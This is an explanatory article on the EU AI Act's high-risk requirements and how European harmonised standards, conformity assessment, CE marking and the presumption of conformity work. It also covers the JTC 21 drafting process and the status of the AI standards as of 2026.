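# European standards for AI and how they fit with conformity assessment and certification

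## What the AI Act requires and how European product law uses standards

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a handful of practices, sets transparency duties for some systems and separate rules for general-purpose models, and leaves most other AI alone. Its heaviest technical duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or a safety component in a surgical robot. The provider of such a system is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Before selling the system in the EU, the provider must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, accuracy, human oversight and other matters.

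The Act states these requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", but no article gives a figure. The detail is supposed to come from European standards, technical documents that experts from companies, research institutes and public bodies draft in private standards organisations. Most of the AI standards are still unfinished. Whether an outside assessor can verify a requirement or only offer an opinion on it depends a good deal on what the standards contain.

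### How EU product law divides the work

The EU did not invent this arrangement for AI. Toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices already come under it.

European product laws once contained the technical details themselves. *The Blue Guide* (Deli-Vidács, 2024), a set of Commission slides on product rules, calls this the Old Approach. Under it, legislators had to amend the law for every new material or design. In 1985 the EU switched to a New Approach, under which legislators write only "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve, and harmonised standards provide the details. A 2008 reform, the New Legislative Framework, kept this division and added common rules to support it. The European Commission now lists three acts in the framework: a regulation on accreditation and market surveillance, a decision that provides a template for new product laws, and a 2019 regulation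 that covers market surveillance in more depth.

The AI Act divides responsibilities among legislators, standards bodies, companies and, for some systems, outside assessors. For CV-sorting software, the European Parliament and the Council have set the result that the company making it must reach. A standards body describes one way to reach it. The company may choose another, but following a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal gives it a legal presumption of conformity. Before the software goes on sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks it against the requirements. The company does this assessment itself for CV-sorting software, but for some other systems a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, must take part. The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

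The CE mark is the provider's own statement, though people often take it for a seal of official approval. The Act defines it as a marking by which "a provider indicates" that the system conforms, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Public authorities mostly get involved after that. National market surveillance authorities can ask a provider to prove conformity and can have a system corrected or taken off the market. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office alone has held this role for certain systems, including (with exceptions) those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

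Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, observe that private bodies both write the standards and assess products against them, while the EU institutions only approve and supervise. This is broadly right up to the point of sale, but public authorities enforce the rules afterwards. Their larger concern is the use of CE marking to certify compliance with fundamental rights, which the AI Act is the first law to do. CE marking originally covered physical safety, and later health and the environment. A test can show whether a lift holds its rated load, but whether a hiring tool discriminates unlawfully depends on the job, the applicants and the law, and is ultimately for a court to decide. For this reason, they hold that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights.

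The argument is strong against any standard presented as settling the whole legal question. It is weaker against narrower checks, such as whether the provider measured error rates separately for men and women, and Gornet and Maxwell themselves accept that standards can help spread good practice.

### Which AI systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples including CV-sorting software for recruitment, exam scoring, and credit scoring that can lead to someone being refused a loan. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

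A system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. However, an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider initially decides whether the exemption applies, and must document its reasoning and register the system. For AI in products, the 2026 amendments exclude from the high-risk class systems that serve solely for convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes, provided that their failure would not endanger health or safety.

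### What Articles 9 to 15 and 17 demand

Put briefly, the provider of a high-risk system has to do the following:

- **Article 9, risk management:** identify, reduce and keep reviewing the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights over the system's whole life.
- **Article 10, data:** use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias.
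- **Article 11, technical documentation:** write down, before marketing the system, the evidence that it complies, and keep that file up to date.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- **Article 13, transparency:** give deployers (the organisations that use the system) clear instructions and the means to interpret its output.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it.
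- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** reach an appropriate level of each, maintain it, and declare the accuracy figures in the instructions.
- **Article 17, quality management:** run a documented system of policies and procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring, incident reporting and staff responsibilities.

Articles 9 to 15 are the essential requirements and apply to the AI system, while Article 17 applies to the organisation that provides it. The European Commission's formal request for standards is divided in almost the same way. It lists ten areas, which cover all the subjects above except technical documentation and add conformity assessment.

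The requirements are vague because Article 8 ties compliance to a system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and the same text has to cover both exam scoring and surgical robots. An error rate that is acceptable in exam scoring might kill a patient in surgery. Any single figure in the law would also quickly become outdated.

### Testing, audit, certification, accreditation and assurance

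People use these words loosely, and the differences matter for what a provider can claim.

Testing produces a measurement. For example, an engineer runs five thousand CVs through recruitment software and records how often it rejects a qualified applicant. Someone must then compare that number with a limit to decide whether the software passes or fails. An audit compares what an organisation does with stated criteria. The auditor reads records, interviews staff and samples past decisions. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or management system meets stated requirements, and it usually rests on tests, audits or both. If an auditor certifies the company's management system, a buyer learns that the company has procedures in order, but not how often the software rejects qualified applicants.

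In accreditation, a national accreditation body examines an assessor and confirms that it is competent to carry out a defined kind of assessment. Accreditation therefore applies to those who assess AI systems, not to the systems themselves.

Article 3 of the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, which contains Articles 8 to 15. The same article lists testing, certification and inspection as activities a third-party assessor may carry out during the assessment. But a provider can also complete a conformity assessment without a third party, so a company may pass one without holding a certificate. A certificate also does not necessarily mean that a company has passed a conformity assessment.

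The Act defines neither "audit" nor "assurance". Assurance is the widest of these terms. In ordinary use, it covers everything that gives outsiders justified confidence in a system, including tests, audits, certificates, the provider's internal reviews and monitoring after release.

### When a requirement is auditable

Suppose a regulator wants cars to have good brakes. If the rule is only that "the brake shall be adequate", two honest and competent engineers can examine the same car and disagree, with no way to settle it. A test can settle the disagreement if the rule is instead that "the vehicle shall stop from 100 km/h within a stated distance, measured by a stated method". The method matters as much as the distance, since wet asphalt, worn tyres or a full load would each change the result.

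The stopping-distance rule is an auditable criterion. It specifies a property, a method of checking it and a pass/fail rule. Once it also specifies the evidence (here, a test record), two competent assessors would reach the same verdict. This is a working definition of "auditable criterion", a term the AI Act does not use.

A criterion can be auditable and still be bad. A rule that allowed a car half a kilometre to stop would satisfy the definition but protect nobody. Somebody has to choose the distance by judging how much risk is tolerable. If the criterion is precise, they make that judgement once, openly and before the test, and every car then faces the same limit.

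A few provisions of the Act set requirements that an assessor can mostly check against records. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other EU or national rules apply. For remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), Article 12 lists what the logs must contain, including the start and end time of each use. Article 14 adds that a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with an exception for some police and border uses.

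Most of the essential requirements look more like the vague brake rule. Data must be "sufficiently representative", and accuracy must be "appropriate". Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but that sentence does not specify who decides this.

One paragraph of Article 9 is only partly checkable. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the system's intended purpose. Suppose the CV-sorting company wrote down in March that its software may wrongly reject at most 5 in 100 qualified applicants, and ran the test in May. An assessor can verify from the dated documents that the company set the limit before testing, and from the results that the software stayed within it. Whether 5 in 100 is an appropriate limit is harder to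 verify because the article gives no number, and the company would have passed the same checks with a limit of 20 in 100.

The standards could make a real difference here, depending on how much they specify. They might set the threshold, fix the metric and test procedure but let the provider choose the threshold, or require only a documented reason for the provider's choices. An assessor can fail a system for performing badly if the standard sets the threshold. If the standard requires only a documented reason, the assessor can fail a provider for missing paperwork, but must otherwise argue about whether the reason is any good.

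### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were originally due on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. Six days before the earlier date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and moved both:

| High-risk AI systems | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
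| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The information page *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 and 12 months.

Late standards were a main reason for the postponement. In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the reasons for a law, EU legislators cite delays in standards, guidance and common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself), as well as the slow appointment of national authorities. They reasoned that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs too far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended deadline in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, after the postponement.

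The Omnibus also changed who has to comply, and when. Machinery is no longer under the Act's main regime. Instead, the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those made for the AI Act. For older systems, a provider that lawfully marketed at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date may keep selling further units without a conformity assessment under the Act, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore still legally buy unassessed CV-sorting software well after December 2027.

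For everyone else the new dates are fixed, because the amended Article 113 contains no clause that postpones them again if the standards are late. If the standard for accuracy, for example, is unfinished in December 2027, a provider must still achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 17 already requires it to document the other means it will use to do so.

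## What following a harmonised standard proves in law

Providers follow harmonised standards mainly to gain the presumption of conformity under Article 40(1) of the AI Act. This presumption determines who has to prove what if an authority later doubts that a system meets the requirements.

### How a standard acquires legal effect

A European standards body first adopts and publishes the standard. The Commission then assesses whether the standard meets the legal requirements it aims to cover. If it does, the Commission publishes the standard's reference (its number and title, not its text) in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts only on that day, as the European Commission (2026) stated in a January decision on medical device standards.

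CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 30 July. The Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. A company that followed the standard fully from August had no presumption of conformity until October. The delay did no harm because the high-risk duties start only in December 2027, but a standard that arrives in November 2027 would leave providers very little time.

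In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the European Commission said its officials assess standards using a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. A standard's wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and compliance must be objectively verifiable. This comes close to requiring auditable criteria. If the Commission applied the checklist strictly, a standard that merely repeated the Act's word "appropriate" would fail.

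The Commission probably cannot apply every item on the checklist strictly. Under the checklist, a standard should set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard such as EN 18286 necessarily covers the company, but the Commission cited it anyway. That seems reasonable, since Article 17 regulates the company too, but it suggests that the checklist fits physical products better than it fits parts of the AI Act.

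### What changes for the provider and the authority

In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page, the presumption of conformity holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". Within that limit, it shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must disprove conformity, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page.

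Suppose a cited standard on accuracy required the maker of CV-sorting software to test it on a sample that resembles real applicants, and to show that it wrongly rejects no more than 5 in 100 qualified people. (No such standard exists.) A company that followed the standard would only have to show that it ran the test properly and that the software passed, instead of having to persuade the authority that its own measure, sample and limit ensured an "appropriate level of accuracy".

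The authority can still win. It might discover that the company tested the software only on people it had already hired, which would mean that the company did not follow the standard and the presumption never arose. It might also raise a requirement that the standard does not cover, such as logging. Or it might accept that the company followed the standard but show that the system still breaks the law, for instance because in real use it rejects one in four qualified applicants over fifty. Only this last case is strictly a rebuttal, and it is the hardest for the authority, which needs its own evidence of how the system behaves.

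Under Article 79, a national authority that restricts a system must indicate whether a shortcoming in a harmonised standard is the cause. If the Commission finds the restriction justified and agrees that the standard is the cause, it must review the standard under Article 81. Under Article 82, an authority can also demand corrections to a system that complies with the Act but presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

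Once cited, a standard gives an equally strong presumption of conformity whether its requirements are strict or vague. In this respect, a vague standard leaves an authority worse off than no standard. If the standard on accuracy required only a documented reason for the limit, a company that chose 20 in 100 and gave a reason would conform, and the authority would have to prove that the law demands more. Without a standard, the company would have to defend its choice.

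A provider that uses another method gets no presumption of conformity. Under Annex IV of the Act, its technical documentation must describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements, including any other standards it used. The Act does not require the provider to prove that its method is as good as the harmonised standard, but where a cited standard exists, an assessor will probably judge the method against it.

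### Annex ZA and the extent of the presumption

A harmonised standard rarely covers a whole law. Annex ZA, a table at the back of the standard, shows which parts of the law the standard aims to cover. Each row pairs a legal provision with the corresponding clauses of the standard, and a remark may limit how far they correspond. The standards body drafts the table, and the Commission reviews it with the rest of the standard before citation.

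A provider can use the table to see which requirements it still has to address. For example, if the table links clause 7 to the accuracy requirement in Article 15 but has no row for cybersecurity, the provider must demonstrate cybersecurity by other means, even if the standard discusses it. Article 40(1) also allows for conformity with "parts" of a standard, so a provider can follow only the clauses for one requirement and claim the presumption of conformity for that requirement alone.

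The table in Annex ZA can match a legal requirement to a clause that is too weak to meet it. For example, it might pair "appropriate level of accuracy" with a clause that only asks for a written accuracy policy. An authority could then argue that the clause does not "cover" the requirement. The wording of Article 40(1) leaves room for that argument, but the authority would be asking a court to disagree with the Commission, which would already have approved the table.

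### Does the presumption extend to quality management?

EN 18286, which covers quality management, is so far the only AI Act standard in the Official Journal, and it is not clear that the presumption of conformity in Article 40(1) extends to that subject. The presumption relates to "the requirements set out in Section 2" of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), but the quality management duty is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3. Read literally, Article 40(1) gives a provider no presumption for following a standard on Article 17.

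The rest of the sentence gives this reading some support. For general-purpose models, it extends the presumption to the "obligations" in Chapter V. Legislators could have added the obligations in Section 3 in the same way but did not.

The Commission has acted on the broader reading. Its request for standards includes quality management, and in its reply to the Ombudsman it discussed Article 17 as a provision for which a standard could give presumption of conformity. It then cited EN 18286, which would have served little purpose if no presumption followed.

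In July 2026 the European Union legislators added a subparagraph to Article 40(2). It requires the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I. The standards are meant to ease "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with the requirements or obligations in "Chapter III, Sections 2 and 3". A recital also mentions cited standards that give a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations". The legislators evidently assumed that the presumption can extend to Section 3.

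But the amendment put that assumption in Article 40(2), which governs what the Commission must request, rather than in Article 40(1), which creates the presumption. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) still refers only to Section 2, and the amendment left Article 41 with the same limit. The change makes the broader reading more plausible, but only the Court of Justice or another amendment can settle the matter.

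Most providers will not notice the difference, because a company that follows EN 18286 has good evidence on either reading, and few authorities will want to reject a standard that the Commission has approved. The difference would matter in a dispute over whether a particular procedure, such as the one for handling complaints from deployers, is good enough. On the literal reading, the company would have to persuade the authority that it is.

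### Objecting to a standard

Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, before or after it is cited, if it considers that the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. If the standard has already been cited, the Commission decides whether to keep the reference, keep it with a restriction, or withdraw it. If not, the Commission may refuse to publish the reference or publish it with a restriction.

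A restriction removes only part of the presumption of conformity. In January 2025 the Commission cited cybersecurity standards for radio equipment on the condition that they give no presumption where a user can choose not to set a password. It could restrict an AI standard in the same way, for example by excluding a clause that lets providers set any accuracy limit they choose. Withdrawal ends the presumption for everyone who relies on the standard, although each provider may still try to show that its system meets the law.

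Companies, researchers and civil society groups cannot make a formal objection. They can comment on a draft during its public enquiry, complain to a market surveillance authority, or lobby a government to object. The Commission, which approved the standard, also decides on the objection.

### Common specifications

If the standards fail, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications instead, but only if it has first asked the standards bodies for a standard. The request must also have failed in one of four ways: no body accepted it, the standards missed their deadline, they do not comply with the request, or they "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". In addition, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard covering the requirement, with no such reference expected within a reasonable period.

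The missed deadlines of 2025 appear to satisfy one of these conditions. As long as the drafts keep advancing, it is debatable whether the remaining standards are "expected" to be cited within a reasonable period.

The condition on fundamental rights is unusual in a law about technical rules. The Act gives no test for it, so two officials could read the same draft standard on bias and disagree about whether it does enough to protect those rights. The Commission can use the condition only before it cites a standard, because a cited standard blocks common specifications on the same requirement. To adopt them after citation, the Commission would first have to withdraw the reference.

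Under Article 41 of the AI Act (Springlex, 2024), common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. However, a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, which the Act does not require of providers that depart from harmonised standards. If the Commission later cites a standard on the same requirement, it must repeal the corresponding specifications.

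There is no sign of common specifications for AI so far. In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission wrote that it was not planning any and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards did not satisfy the requirements. Guidance could help providers understand what the Commission expects, but it would not give them a presumption of conformity.

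### What the Court of Justice has decided

Private organisations write the standards, so it was long unclear whether the EU's courts could rule on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union first addressed the question in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). James Elliott had bought crushed stone from Irish Asphalt for a building in Dublin. When cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings, it blamed pyrite in the stone and sued. The contract required the stone to meet an Irish standard based on a harmonised European one, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to treat the European standard.

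The Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard because such standards become part of EU law once the Commission cites them. It pointed to the Commission's control over the process and the legal effects of citation. But it also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court on how to establish whether the stone met the contract. According to a summary of the ruling by EU Law Radar, a site that follows EU case law, national law alone determines whether such a standard supplies an implied term of a private contract.

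This limits what a provider can expect from the presumption, which applies for the purposes of the AI Act, mainly in dealings with market surveillance authorities. By the reasoning in *James Elliott*, if an employer sued the maker of CV-sorting software for breach of contract, the maker could use its conformity with a cited standard as evidence, but the presumption would not oblige the court to find in the maker's favour. The same probably applies if a rejected applicant sues for discrimination, although no court has yet ruled on an AI standard.

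The scope of the phrase "part of EU law" is disputed. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* argues that the judgment concerns only the Court's jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts. On that reading, the judgment does little to settle whether standards must satisfy the constitutional principles that apply to legislation.

The Court's March 2024 judgment in *Public.Resource.Org* made the narrow view harder to defend. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards' legal effects made them part of EU law, and people must have free access to the law. The case concerned access to documents rather than a question from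 a national court, so the Court had treated harmonised standards as part of EU law outside the setting to which the opinion confines that idea.

Neither judgment settles whether a court can strike down the content of a standard. The Commission's decision to cite the standard is easier to challenge. Since *James Elliott*, the Commission has moved these citations from the information series of the Official Journal to the series for legislation. A national court that doubts such a decision is valid can refer the question to the Court of Justice, which would then have to consider whether the Commission was right to find that the standard satisfied the law. If the standard set a stopping distance, the judges could at least compare that number with the evidence on accidents, but if it only required "suitable" metrics, they would have to decide what "suitable" means before they could decide whether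 the requirement is enough.

### Who can read the AI standards

The 2024 judgment gives the public a right to ask the Commission for a cited harmonised standard. That right should now cover EN 18286, which people would otherwise have to buy from the national members of CEN and CENELEC. The judgment does not abolish the standards bodies' copyright or require them to post their documents online for free.

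The European Commission argues that the judgment does not apply to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference is published in the Official Journal. It adds that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, so it must refuse requests for them.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, had complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy, arguing that the rule of law requires openness while the standards are being written. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to increase transparency around the development of EU standards for AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her recommendations do not bind the Commission.

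The Commission's reading follows naturally from the judgment, which rests on the legal effects of cited standards. But under this reading, the public has a right to the text only after the experts have made the most important decisions, such as whether to set an error limit or leave it to the provider. By then, an outsider who thinks the limit is too loose can no longer comment on the draft and has to find a government or the European Parliament willing to object.

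## How the AI standards are commissioned, drafted and approved

The Commission chooses the subjects of harmonised standards, and experts then draft them. It orders the standards through a standardisation request, a formal decision that lists what it wants and which legal provisions each standard must serve. It later assesses the finished standards against both the request and the law.

### The Commission's request

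The Commission issued its first request for AI standards, M/593, in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, accepted the request. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which had existed since June 2021, took on the drafting.

In June 2025 the European Commission repealed M/593 and issued M/613 (*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*), which matches the final text of the Act. M/613 covers the same ten subjects as M/593 and requires CEN and CENELEC to address technical documentation in the standards on those subjects, particularly the one on quality management.

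The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision. CEN and CENELEC had already reported significant delays in September 2024, and they missed the new date for every standard. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. EU law defines a harmonised standard as one adopted on the basis of a Commission request, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace M/613 to cover any draft unfinished by then.

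The drafts can also be judged against M/613, which requires the standards to include, where applicable, testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods to assess compliance". Like the Commission's checklist, this wording comes close to requiring auditable criteria.

However, the words "where applicable" leave room for exceptions, and the Commission's instructions on accuracy are looser. The standard must ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, but it must also require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own metrics and levels. It has to supply metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified". A standard could therefore meet the Commission's demand for verifiable criteria without setting numerical limits. For example, it could let the maker of CV-sorting software choose its own error limit, as long as the maker has to declare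 the limit and measure against it properly.

The drafters must also reflect the state of the art, which M/613 defines as established good practice rather than the latest experimental research. This is a conservative choice for AI, because a test method published last year may be better than the established one and still not qualify.

M/613 does not cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A code of practice now applies to them instead, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how providers should divide responsibility for systemic risk under it. The standards are still supposed to work for high-risk systems built on such models.

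### What the Commission's scientists expected

The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's science service, explains why JTC 21 could not save time on the most important subjects by adopting existing standards from ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards bodies. Their AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses the AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

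CV-sorting software that turns away qualified older applicants illustrates the difference. For the company, the risk is a lawsuit or bad publicity. The applicants lose the job whether or not they find out why they were rejected. But if they never find out, the company's risk is small, and it could reasonably rank that risk below a server failure.

The European Commission also ruled ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for Article 17. It did so because, as it wrote in its reply to the Ombudsman, the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in how they understand "risk" and in what their management systems are for. M/613 now bars CEN and CENELEC from basing harmonised standards on international ones unless they can ensure compatibility with the Act's purpose and approach.

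JTC 21 therefore had to write most of the central standards itself, which slowed it down. By the time of the brief, it had listed 37 standardisation activities in support of the Act, and the Joint Research Centre reported that the committee's members often struggled to agree on new projects and their scope. The extra time was probably worth it for risk management, where a standard with the wrong definition of risk would have protected the wrong people. It is harder to justify for logging, because a timestamp is the same whether it serves the company or the applicant, and JTC 21 is developing one logging standard in parallel with ISO and IEC.

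The brief also covers how precise the standards should be. Documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. But a long list of abstract requirements would be "highly counterproductive", because providers would have more to comply with and assessors would still have nothing definite to check.

The Joint Research Centre accepted that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted general requirements to ensure that those a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate". That is a sensible aim, but whether the requirements achieve it depends on what counts as a demonstration. For example, a standard might require a provider of CV-screening software to compare the software's error rate with that of experienced recruiters reading the same CVs. An assessor could check that comparison more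 easily than a written explanation.

### How a draft moves through JTC 21

JTC 21 divides its work among five working groups. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces with the committee's task group on inclusiveness, the first group handles strategy and coordination. The second drafts the standards on risk and quality management, the third on data and bias, and the fourth on transparency, oversight and accuracy. The fifth deals with cybersecurity.

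Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies. Luxembourg's national commission on AI standards, for instance, has 28 delegates, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, the country's official quality portal. The experts debate the text in the working groups, but the national bodies vote on it, because they are the members of CEN and CENELEC.

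In a working group, a project editor prepares the draft, collects comments and circulates a revised version with an answer to each comment. An expert who disagrees with an answer can ask the group to reconsider it. The group drafting the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight circulated its revised version in December 2025, accepted such requests until 4 January, and went through them in two meetings the same week.

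After that, a draft normally goes through these steps:

1. **Commission review:** for the AI standards, the working group sends its draft to the Commission before the public sees it.
2. **Public enquiry:** the national bodies collect comments from anyone interested and vote on the draft.
3. **Revision:** the working group goes through the comments and changes the text.
4. **Formal vote:** the national bodies vote on the revised text.
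5. **Publication:** CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard.
6. **Citation:** the Commission assesses the final text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

Seven European Commission officials are registered as counsellors in JTC 21, where they attend meetings and explain the law but do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in progress. According to the Commission, the main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

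For other product laws, the Commission often hires outside consultants to assess the standards. It wrote to the Ombudsman that serious problems commonly surfaced late under that arrangement and led to rejections or further revisions. For AI, it uses its own staff, mostly from the AI Office. Five of the seven counsellors come from a unit whose expertise the Commission also plans to use in the final assessment. This should mean that fewer problems surface late, but some officials may have to judge a text they helped to steer for years, and they may find it hard to reject.

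National bodies can reject a draft at the enquiry stage, as they did with the quality management standard in the enquiry that closed in January 2026. The draft had too little support, both by number of members and when members were weighted by population. The national bodies and others also submitted 1,288 comments, which the working group took to a five-day meeting in London in March.

### The decision to skip a vote

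By autumn 2025 every deadline had passed. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted in mid-October to make the key standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote.

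The small group is the less worrying measure. It concentrates influence in the few people who have time for intensive drafting, and they are more likely to work for large companies than for small charities. But the working groups can still comment on its drafts, and the public enquiry follows as usual.

A more serious drawback of skipping the formal vote is that comments made in the enquiry would not change the text before publication, as they normally can. CEN-CENELEC stated that JTC 21 would address them "in the next version of the standards". If a consumer group pointed out in the enquiry that a bias test ignores disabled applicants, the standard would still be published with the flaw, even if everyone agreed. Once the Commission cited the standard, providers could rely on it until JTC 21 finished the next version. The Commission could refuse to cite it or restrict the citation, but that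 would bring back the delay that skipping the vote was supposed to avoid.

CEN and CENELEC defend the measure as exceptional and temporary, and say they consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers and small firms. The national bodies still vote at the enquiry, which a draft must pass before the exception applies, but they lose the chance to vote on an improved text.

EN 18286, the quality management standard, does not appear to have skipped the formal vote. Its draft failed the enquiry, so it did not qualify to skip the vote, and a standards catalogue lists a formal approval vote that closed in June 2026. CEN and CENELEC published the standard at the end of July, six months after the failed enquiry. The vote therefore added little time in this case, which weakens the argument for skipping it with the other standards.

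In October 2026 the Commission proposed new general rules on standard-setting that would cut the average time from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and clarify when it may use common specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). JTC 21 has not been especially slow against the six-year average, since EN 18286 appeared a little over three years after the first request. The original deadline of April 2025 allowed less than two years for ten subjects, in a field with few suitable standards to build on, and legislators were still rewriting the law for the first half of that time.

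### The standards and their progress

The table lists the standards that JTC 21 is preparing for the Act and the latest recorded stage of each. Except for EN 18286, the stages come from ETUC (February 2026) and Portail Qualité (July 2026), and some drafts may have advanced since.

| Number | Subject | Article | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published July 2026; cited October 2026 |
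| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Sent to the Commission before enquiry by February 2026; draft in July |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026; draft in July |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026; draft in July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Sent to the Commission by February 2026 as part of a joint draft; separate draft in July |
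| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | AI system logging | 12, in part | Enquiry until 10 February 2026; draft in July |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Same joint draft in February 2026; separate draft in July |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Same joint draft in February 2026; separate draft in July |
| Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Due to go to the Commission in February 2026; absent from the July list |
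| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision systems | 15, accuracy | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language processing systems | 15, accuracy | Approved with comments by February 2026; draft in July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | Draft in July 2026 |

JTC 21 renumbered the prEN 18229 drafts in 2026, which makes older guides confusing. In February there were two parts. The first covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covered accuracy and robustness. By July, logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate part, and prEN 18229-2 now covered transparency. Accuracy and robustness are missing from Portail Qualité's list, but it includes only the major projects, so JTC 21 may not have dropped the work. M/613 still requires standards on both.

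JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report, prCEN/CLC/TR 18347, that explains how the standards fit together but sets no requirements of its own.

### Who writes the standards

In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the bodies writing the AI standards are heavily skewed towards the technology industry. It objected that companies were writing rules for their own products behind closed doors, including rules on preventing violations of fundamental rights.

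The European Commission responded by citing a spring 2025 survey by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission added that industry should have a central role anyway, because companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards.

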